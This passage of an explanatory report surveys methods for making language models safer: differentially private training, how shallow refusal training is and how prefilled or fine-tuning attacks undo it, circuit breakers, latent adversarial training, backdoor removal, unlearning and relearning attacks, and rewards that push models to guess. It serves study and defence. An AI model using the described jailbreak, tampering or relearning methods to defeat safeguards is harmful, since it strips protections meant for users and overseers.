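If ε is 1, no result can be more than e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely with a given record in the training data as without it, apart from δ. If ε is 2, the ratio is at most e² ≈ 7.4. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that someone's record is in the training data of an HIV clinic's model. No analysis of the model could make the neighbour more than 23% sure if ε is 1, or 45% sure if ε is 2. These are worst cases, but they show that an ε of 2 does not make membership inference harmless.

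The limit is more reassuring about the risk that a model will repeat secrets. A model trained without a patient's random nine-digit identity number has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it. If the number appears in only one training record and ε is 2, that chance rises to at most about seven or eight in a billion, provided δ is far below one in a billion.

The guaranteed protection weakens quickly as ε grows, because ε is an exponent. At an ε of 8 the ratio is about 3,000, and at 16 it is almost 9 million. Some studies use values this large. Their models may still leak little in practice, but the proof guarantees almost no protection.

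### One private update

The standard method, DP-SGD, comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). It modifies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary practice of updating the parameters from a small random batch of examples at a time. As *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains, DP-SGD limits each example's contribution to the update and then adds noise.

Consider a model with only two parameters and a batch of four patient records. The software first computes a separate gradient for each record. It then shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, here 1, without changing its direction:

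g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| B | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| C | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| D | (0.5, −0.4) | 0.64 | (0.5, −0.4) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.8, 1.0). The software draws a random number for each parameter from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 1, it might draw (−0.7, 0.4), and adding this to the sum gives (0.1, 1.4). Dividing by four gives an average of (0.025, 0.35), and with a step size of 0.1 the parameters move by (−0.0025, −0.035).

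Ordinary training would have moved the parameters by (−0.155, −0.205), almost entirely because of the third record. With clipping, removing that record changes the sum of the gradients from (0.8, 1.0) to (0.2, 0.2). The difference has a length of 1, the most any record can contribute, and the noise is about as large. Someone who sees only the noisy result can't tell with any confidence whether the third patient's record was in the batch.

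*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before averaging. Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, but after averaging them, and in this example the third record would then still have determined the direction of the update. Clipping each gradient separately also makes DP-SGD slow, since many software libraries do not give easy access to the gradients of single examples.

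Clipping and noise affect some patients more than others. A record unlike the rest tends to produce a large gradient, so clipping removes most of what the model could have learned from it. This may help explain why DP-SGD can amplify existing biases. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists this among the method's drawbacks, along with lower accuracy and sensitivity to settings such as C and σ.

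### Adding up the steps

Every update reveals a little about the records in its batch, and a program called a privacy accountant tracks the total. The simplest method adds up the worst case for each step. Keeping the total ε at 2 over 100,000 steps would then limit each step to an ε of 0.00002, which would require an enormous amount of noise.

This sum greatly overestimates the total privacy loss. The privacy loss of a step is the logarithm of how many times more probable its noisy result is with a given record than without it. Depending on the noise, this loss can be positive or negative, so the losses partly cancel over many steps. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* introduced the moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of these losses instead of adding up their worst cases, then converts the total into an ε for a chosen δ. Choosing batches at random also reduces the privacy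 loss, because most steps don't involve a given record and the attacker doesn't know which ones do.

### VaultGemma

The best-known privately trained language model is Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software used to train VaultGemma, reports that Google has also privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, not personal details the model may have memorised during pretraining. It would be enough for a clinic that fine-tunes a downloaded model and wants to protect its own notes.

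VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most about one in 9 billion. Google trained it with a noise multiplier of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. Averaging over such large batches reduces the noise to about a millionth of the clipping limit for each parameter, but it also takes a lot of computation. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, four times the size of its dataset. The largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 times as many parameters, was pretrained on less than a third as many tokens.

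To measure how much VaultGemma had memorised, the team took about a million passages from its training data, gave it 50 tokens of each and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. VaultGemma never reproduced a passage, even when the team counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. Every earlier and later Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some.

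The loss of ability is large, as a comparison with a non-private model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 shows:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a scene continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

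The team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Performance fell most on general knowledge, as one would expect from a method that limits how much a model can learn from any single passage.

The guarantee applies to each sequence rather than to each person. Google's team sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate sequence. For a passage with seven copies, the guaranteed ε can be as high as 7 × 2 = 14, which allows a ratio of about 1.2 million. Removing duplicates therefore also strengthens the guarantee. The clinic would have the same problem if it protected single notes. Patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had about 14 notes each, so the clinic should treat all of a patient's notes as one record and clip their combined gradient.

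### Proved and measured protection

The proof behind DP-SGD assumes a very well-informed attacker. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the proof as a game in which the attacker knows the noise level, the sampling rate and both datasets, D and D′. The attacker receives a noisy update and has to work out which dataset produced it. A real attacker who sees only the finished model knows much less.

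The proof also does not depend on how the attack works. Any method of deciding whether a record was in the training data defines a set of models for which the answer is "yes". The definition limits how much one record can change the probability of every such set, so it covers methods that do not exist yet and attackers with unlimited computing power. For the same reason, nobody can undo the guarantee by fine-tuning or otherwise modifying a published model, unless they have the private data from somewhere else.

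However, the proof applies to the algorithm, so a programming mistake can break the privacy guarantee without affecting how the model behaves. *JAX-Privacy* warns that correct implementations are hard to write and audit because all the components have to fit together exactly. Differential privacy also doesn't protect material the model receives after training. The clinic's privately trained assistant can repeat everything in a referral letter it opens.

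A differential privacy proof sets an upper limit on what any attacker can learn, but adversarial training offers no comparable assurance. Its inner loop and the RobustBench tests both search for damaging changes to the input, and failing to find one does not show that none exists. The tests therefore give only a lower limit on the damage an attacker can do, and measured robustness can fall when attackers adapt to the defence.

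Researchers can also prove that a model is robust, but with some loss of accuracy. One approach is to build networks with a proven, fixed limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends it to models with a billion parameters. Another is randomised smoothing, which works at inference. *LipNeXt* compares CIFAR-10 results for networks trained without extra synthetic data. The best of these against the largest alterations had a proven accuracy of 49.0%, and an accuracy of 71.6% on unaltered images. The leading model on RobustBench is 87.3% accurate under attack, for slightly larger alterations measured in the same way. Some of the difference must come from training data and architecture, but much of it probably comes from the accuracy lost in making robustness provable and from successful alterations that the test's attacks may have missed.

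### Why neither method prevents hallucination

The objectives of adversarial training and differential privacy don't depend on whether an unfamiliar statement is true. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input, so it doesn't help when the nurse asks an ordinary question and the model never learned the answer. It also doesn't teach a model to be less confident when it is wrong. When Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified altered digits, it still assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%.

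Differential privacy can make hallucination worse. Clipping and noise suppress rare facts as much as private details, because both appear in only a few records. The model still generates answers about facts it hasn't learned. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* found that noise spreads the model's predictions over more tokens, including wrong ones.

In the study, models wrote encyclopaedia articles, and another language model checked each claim against the real article. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the articles did not exist when it was trained. The researchers also fine-tuned an older model with 6 billion parameters on new articles about AI. After fine-tuning without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct. With an ε of 8, 31.6% were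 correct, slightly below the 32.9% before fine-tuning. Automated checks are imperfect, but human reviewers also found more false and unsupported claims after private training, in a comparison that used an ε of 16. Private training therefore made the model less accurate while providing only a very weak formal guarantee.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. When ε was 13 or lower, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. These thresholds may not hold for other models. VaultGemma answers some trivia questions correctly with an ε of 2, presumably because its huge batches dilute the noise far more than those in a small experiment.

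Private fine-tuning did not significantly affect what the 6-billion-parameter model had already learned without noise. The clinic could therefore train its assistant on published drug guidelines without DP-SGD, since they contain no patient data, and use DP-SGD only for the patient notes. The assistant probably would not learn the dose of an uncommon drug from a few patients' notes.

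## Training stage: refusal, unlearning and rewards for admitting uncertainty

The clinic's assistant should decline to say what dose of an opioid will make a patient addicted, and it should admit when it doesn't know a child's dose of an uncommon drug. Developers teach both behaviours in post-training, usually by rewarding some replies over others. Adversarial training on images and differential privacy don't teach these behaviours. Other methods act on the model's activations to try to disable or remove dangerous knowledge.

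### How post-training teaches refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs dangerous requests with refusals and trains the model to predict each token of the refusal. The loss is the same as in pretraining but is computed only on the reply.

In preference tuning, the better reply to a request x is a refusal y⁺ and the worse one is a helpful but dangerous answer y⁻. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

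L = −log σ( β · [ log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here p₀ is the model before tuning, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β sets how closely the model stays to p₀. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability relative to the dangerous answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's rankings of replies gives dangerous replies low scores. Developers include ordinary requests in the training data for all three methods, because a model trained only on refusals would soon refuse harmless requests too.

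All three objectives depend only on the text of replies. A model can satisfy them without losing anything it learned about opioids in pretraining.

### A safeguard in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models and the base models they were built from. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made the base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model had learned from its pretraining text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help.

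Refusal training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability of a harmful reply h is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

The probability of a harmful reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so training can bring it close to zero by lowering only the probability of the first token. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of chat models and their base models at each position of a harmful reply, and found large differences over the first few tokens and small ones after that.

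The usual methods do little to correct this. People writing example refusals don't start them with dangerous instructions and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it rarely gets a low score for continuing one.

As a result, the safeguard often fails once a reply is past its first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and when they supplied 40, it did so in 57.0%.

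Further training can also weaken the safeguard, even when the training data is harmless. After fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 23.4% of harmful instructions, up from 1.5%. Fine-tuning on database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and on school mathematics to 3.3%. The second chat model, from Google's Gemma family, started at 1.8% and never rose above 2.9% on the same three datasets, so the damage depends heavily on the model. Deliberate attacks worked on both models. When Llama was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its rate reached 87.9% after six gradient updates, which changed its predictions most at the start of the reply.

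### Making refusal deeper

One remedy is to train on examples that people don't naturally write. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a reply starts with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switches to a refusal. In half of the training steps they left out the harmful start, so that the model was also trained on ordinary refusals. After fine-tuning on this mixture and on ordinary requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a 40-token harmful opening in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%. An automated search for jailbreak text succeeded on 18.4% of the instructions, down from 36.5%. The model lost little general quality, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

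They also changed the loss for later fine-tuning, so that it would alter the opening tokens less. The new loss multiplies each token's gradient by a weight:

w = 2σ( β · [ log p₀ − log p ] )

where p₀ and p are the token's probabilities before and during fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning has already made a token 2.7 times as probable as it was. If the token is one of the second to fifth in the reply, where β is 2, its weight falls to about 0.24 and it has much less effect on further updates. For later tokens β is 0.1, and the weight is still about 0.95.

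Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on conversation summaries raised harmful compliance to 3.2% with this loss, compared with 23.4% with the ordinary loss, and the summaries were almost as good. The clinic could use it when training on patient notes, and a company that sells fine-tuning as a service could require customers to use it. But someone who downloads an open-weight model to remove its refusals would use the ordinary loss.

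More recent work still concentrates safety training on a few positions but tries to choose better ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. The effect of training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The defence no longer depends on a stock phrase such as "I cannot", but the model's predictions for the rest of the answer are again much like those of the model before this training.

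*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models still detect harm well into a harmful reply, even when they keep writing it. The method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through the reply and reads the model's activations there. The longer a harmful reply ran, the easier it was to distinguish from a harmless one. The signal was much weaker at the reply's ordinary words, which may help explain why the model doesn't stop.

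### Redirecting harmful activations

Circuit breaking tries to stop a harmful reply at any point by disrupting the activations that produce it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start with a frozen copy of the model and a second copy that they train. They feed both copies harmful replies and compare their activations, h₀ in the frozen copy and h in the other. The first part of the loss is

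L₁ = max( 0, cos(h, h₀) )

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original activations were (3, 4), new activations of (4, −3) would bring the loss to zero. The model then has little of the pattern it needs to continue, and its reply tends to become nonsense.

The second part protects ordinary behaviour. On a retain set of harmless conversations and correct refusals, the loss is the distance between the two copies' activations:

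L₂ = ‖h − h₀‖

Training begins with all the weight on L₁ and ends with equal weight on both. Zou and colleagues also found it useful to delete the users' requests from the harmful examples and keep only the replies. With the requests left in, a model that already refuses well would produce activations related to refusal, and training would disrupt those instead of the harmful ones.

Circuit breaking cut Llama-3-8B's average rate of harmful compliance across plain requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8%. For attacks that supply the start of the reply, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, which is good evidence that the method affects more than the first few tokens. General ability hardly changed. On another model, conventional adversarial training left the average at 31.7% and made conversation clearly worse, while circuit breaking reduced the average to 9.8%.

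Those figures may overstate how well the defence resists attackers who have the model's parameters. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to an attack on the model's input embeddings, and the attack then succeeded every time.

### Training against disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training uses the two nested loops of adversarial training, but the inner loop changes the model's activations instead of its input. In the version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested, the inner loop looks for a disturbance δ that produces a particular bad reply y⁻:

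δ* = the δ that minimises ℓ( g(f(x) + δ), y⁻ ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The outer loop then trains the model to give the good reply y⁺ despite the disturbance:

min over θ of ℓ( g(f(x) + δ*), y⁺ )

Here f stands for the layers before the disturbance and g for those after it. The researchers disturbed four layers at once, and only at the positions of the user's request. They hoped this would cover many jailbreaks that differ in wording but have similar effects inside the model.

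They combined the method with training on disturbed embeddings and applied both to Llama-3-8B. Jailbreaks written by another language model succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone, and attacks that supplied the start of a reply succeeded 6.8% of the time, compared with 13.5%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Training took nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, which is modest for adversarial training on text. A method that searches for actual jailbreak text at every stage took more than 6,500 times as much.

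The method also helped remove backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which a secret phrase set off harmful replies and trained them without using the phrase. DPO alone did little, and in one case strengthened the backdoor. Adding latent adversarial training improved the behaviour markedly in all five models, but the researchers needed a rough idea of what the hidden behaviour was.

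### Unlearning by misdirection

Refusals and circuit breaking deal with harmful replies in general. Unlearning targets a subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains on a forget set of text about the subject and a retain set of other text. Its loss is

L = E_forget ‖h − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h − h₀‖²

On the forget set, the loss pushes the activations h at one layer towards a meaningless target. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), this target is a random vector u of length 1, which the developer picks once and multiplies by a constant c. On the retain set, the loss keeps the activations near their original values h₀. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts. Later layers then receive noise when the text is about dangerous viruses and roughly their usual input otherwise.

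*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the tests of hazardous knowledge used in *Deep Ignorance*. An early version of RMU chose a more meaningful target by comparing the model's activations on prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". It then pushed the forget set's activations in the novice's direction. This reduced one 7-billion-parameter model's hazardous biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, and its MMLU score by only 1.5 points.

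The unlearning also removed too much. The model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its introductory virology, which a clinic would want. The retain set contained only general Wikipedia articles, so the training loss did not distinguish harmless virology from harmful virology.

Initial tests suggested that unlearning had removed the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak search had succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned model still produced only gibberish.

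### How much further training these methods survive

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B, then tried to restore it. Some attacks changed only the prompt, while others tampered with the model's activations or parameters. The most effective tampering attack was fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples.

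| Method | Hazardous biology before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

For six of the eight methods, one training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. A model cannot learn much virology in one step, so most of the knowledge must have already been in the model. Filtered models, by contrast, withstood up to 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

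TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, resisted attacks well, but the resulting model could barely write fluent text. It may have resisted them partly because it had few abilities left to recover.

The results for latent adversarial training conflict. When Sheshadri and colleagues retrained unlearned models on two examples for up to 20 steps, the models regained 74.7% of the lost score without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it. Che and colleagues found that models unlearned with RMU regained more when latent adversarial training was added. The two groups used different models and settings. In both studies, a determined attacker could recover most of the knowledge.

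Unlearning appears more effective when a model stays on the developer's servers and users control only the prompt. The best prompt attack raised RMU's score to 34% and circuit breaking's to 28%. Developers can still use fine-tuning attacks on such a model to get a cautious estimate of what a new jailbreak might achieve, because on 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues examined, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

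*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that unlearning is no more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning, because both mainly hide knowledge. This weakness also affects privacy. If the clinic uses unlearning to make its assistant forget a patient, it should assume that someone with a copy of the parameters could recover the notes.

### Evidence of deeper removal

The strongest evidence against that conclusion comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They began by asking why relearning is so easy. A model's activations vary a great deal in a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly in thousands of others. Ordinary unlearning changes mostly the few dominant directions, and further training on almost any related text changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that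 an attacker reverses in T steps is about

1 − exp(−k · v · T)

where v is the variance of activations in that direction and k is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has reversed 90% of the change in the first, only about 2% of the change in the second is gone.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which shifted the changes to the minor directions. They combined this with an earlier method that filters dominant directions out of the gradient updates.

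Their test separates hidden knowledge from newly learned facts. They made the model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest. The attacker's fine-tuning data didn't contain the tested facts, so the model could answer correctly only if it still held them or guessed well.

On questions about cyberattacks, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.6%. RMU reduced the score to 28.7%, but fine-tuning raised it to 54.6%, reversing about 90% of the drop. The best combination of methods reduced the score to 25.9%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 31.6%. This combination barely reduced general knowledge. Its MMLU score was 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model and 52.8% after RMU. Results for hazardous biology were similar. Most of the improvement came from the earlier gradient filter,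 and the new loss function did little without it.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a different approach that also slowed relearning. It starts with NPO, an unlearning method that treats the forget set as the rejected replies in a preference objective, and adds a procedure meant to make the model resist relearning. Fine-tuning on 60 samples raised the hazardous biology score of a model trained with NPO alone from 26% to 63%. With the added procedure, the score after the same attack was 36%.

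These results make it hard to argue that unlearning can only hide knowledge, but they don't yet show that an unlearned model is safe to publish. The formula from Xiao and colleagues implies that more steps recover more knowledge, although they argue that the minor directions would remain hard to reconstruct. They also didn't test jailbreaks or whether compressing the model restores the lost knowledge.

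### Why guessing pays

Post-training could also reduce hallucination by teaching a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models teaches them to guess instead.

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is right with probability p scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering is therefore better even when p is 1%. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will get models that guess. A search tool doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average whenever the search finds nothing useful.

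Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let t be the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. If an error costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (Kalai and colleagues print it as 2, but their own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure of a child's dose expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain.

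They want each question's instructions to state the threshold, so that the same model can guess more readily in a quiz than in a clinic. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt it, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside dozens of tests that reward guessing. The scheme still depends on the model's confidence being accurate, because a model that is 90% sure of answers it gets right half the time will keep answering when it should admit uncertainty.

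### Experiments that reward abstention

The same arithmetic applies to rewards in reinforcement learning. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave two small models 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward r for "I don't know". If a model's chance of being correct is p, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is higher than r only when p is above (1 + r)/2. They used four-option questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

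| Reward r | Confidence needed to answer | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

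A blind guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining when r is −0.5. As this predicts, neither model abstained in the first trained row.

Without the option to abstain, Qwen answered 67.5% of questions correctly and 32.5% wrongly. Training with the highest reward cut wrong answers by about 22 percentage points and correct ones by nearly 20, so almost half of its abstentions replaced answers that would have been right. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have removed about 28 points of correct answers and 13 points of wrong ones, so the model was only modestly better than chance at choosing when to abstain.

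Granite, the smaller model, stopped attempting answers altogether, because "I don't know" guaranteed a reward of 0.3 on every question. The useful range of rewards differs from model to model. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems before training, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. With r at −0.25, it solved more problems but still never abstained. The researchers then fine-tuned it first on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". With r at −0.5, it then abstained on 39% of problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%. Using "I don't know" as the training answer only for questions the model had got wrong worked less well, probably because this made up about 60%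 of the training answers.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

Abstention training assumes that a model has some usable sign of its own ignorance. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a sign in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each reply, they compared the model's score for the likeliest token that begins an answer with its score for the likeliest token that begins an admission of ignorance. The gap between the two scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, at 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

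Nguyen and colleagues traced the gap to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those in earlier layers favoured giving an answer, and those in later layers counteracted this, often too weakly to reverse the decision. The researchers therefore describe this kind of hallucination as a failure of control, not of knowledge. As with refusal, the model has learned something relevant that its reply does not reflect, but here developers want training to make the model express that information instead of withholding it.

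Their questions were unanswerable for reasons such as an unknown future event or a missing document. A question about a drug dose that the model has only partly learned is harder, because a correct answer exists and the model may give a wrong number without any internal sign of error.

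## Architecture stage: removable parameters and separation of instructions from data

Refusal training and most unlearning methods leave dangerous knowledge spread through a model's parameters, where further training can restore it. A developer can instead concentrate that knowledge in one part of the network during training, then delete that part before release. Architecture can also limit the effect of an attacker's text, for example by preventing a hidden instruction in a referral letter from making a clinic's AI assistant send an email.

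### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, an example can update any parameter that helped to process it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask, a set of numbers that depends on the example. A 1 in the mask lets a gradient through and a 0 blocks it, so the developer can choose which parts of the network learn from which text.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters. For the word "California", the masks let gradients through only one dimension of the activations in the middle layers. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the masks had not applied to those words. The researchers call this effect absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a topic, it also helps to predict related text, which leaves less error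 for the other parts to learn from.

They then used routing to remove knowledge. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. At first, the deletion damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of virology papers, but a little fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After retraining on two virology examples, the model's loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology, but only 0.03 higher on web text.

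### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a less damaging way to apply the masks. The original method blocks gradients partway through the network, which alters the updates to earlier layers. It also lets some unwanted text update parameters the developer means to keep. Their version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes every gradient normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero.

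The developer first reserves a small "forget" part in every layer. In the main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads (parallel units that each carry out attention) and 64 of 4,096 neurons. All other parameters belong to the "retain" part. Training then treats three groups of text differently:

| Training text | Forget part during prediction | Updates forget part | Updates retain part |
|---|---|---|---|
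| Labelled as unwanted | Active | Yes | No |
| Labelled as harmless | Set to zero | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled | Active | Yes | Yes |

For the retain part, the update rule is

θ ← θ − η · m · ∂L/∂θ

where m is 0 for unwanted text and 1 for everything else. Setting the forget part to zero on harmless text teaches the rest of the network to work without it. After training, the developer sets the forget part to zero permanently.

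### Why missed labels do less damage

When a data filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. Suppose an article about a cattle market includes a paragraph on animal viruses, and nobody labels it as biology. Under SGTM, the forget part has already learned about viruses from labelled text, so it contributes to the prediction and stores much of the new information. Deleting the forget part then removes most of that information too.

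Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled data leaks into the rest of the network by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters meant to hold Spanish, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. A data filter that missed the same text would have let all of it into the network.

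Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but the largest K2-Horizon model is nearly 6,000 times the size of the 64-million-parameter model. Absorption may be only part of the explanation. Unlabelled Spanish changed the forget part much more than English did, as the theory predicts, but the two languages changed the retain part by similar amounts. The researchers suspect the direction of those changes matters as well as their size.

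### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that deleted only biology articles and a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

They expressed the effects as compute penalties. A penalty of 6% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 6% less computation. A negative penalty means the model improved. The filtered models had a negative penalty on general knowledge because they trained on more general-knowledge text in place of the deleted articles.

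| Method | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 6% | 38% | 99% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge but preserved more of the related sciences than the strict filter did, which would matter to a clinic. Its penalty on general knowledge was 5%, according to an appendix to the paper.

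The last column shows how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. SGTM took about two-thirds as much as the whole training set contained, so an attacker would gain little by starting from the released model. RMU, the unlearning method, took a seventh as much. SGTM was no more durable than strict filtering, though, and it was about as durable as weak filtering when compared with filtered models that had equal general knowledge. Its advantage over filtering is therefore its tolerance of bad labels. All of these results are based on how well the models predict text, because models this small score too poorly on tests of dangerous knowledge for those tests to be useful.

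### One model for several kinds of user

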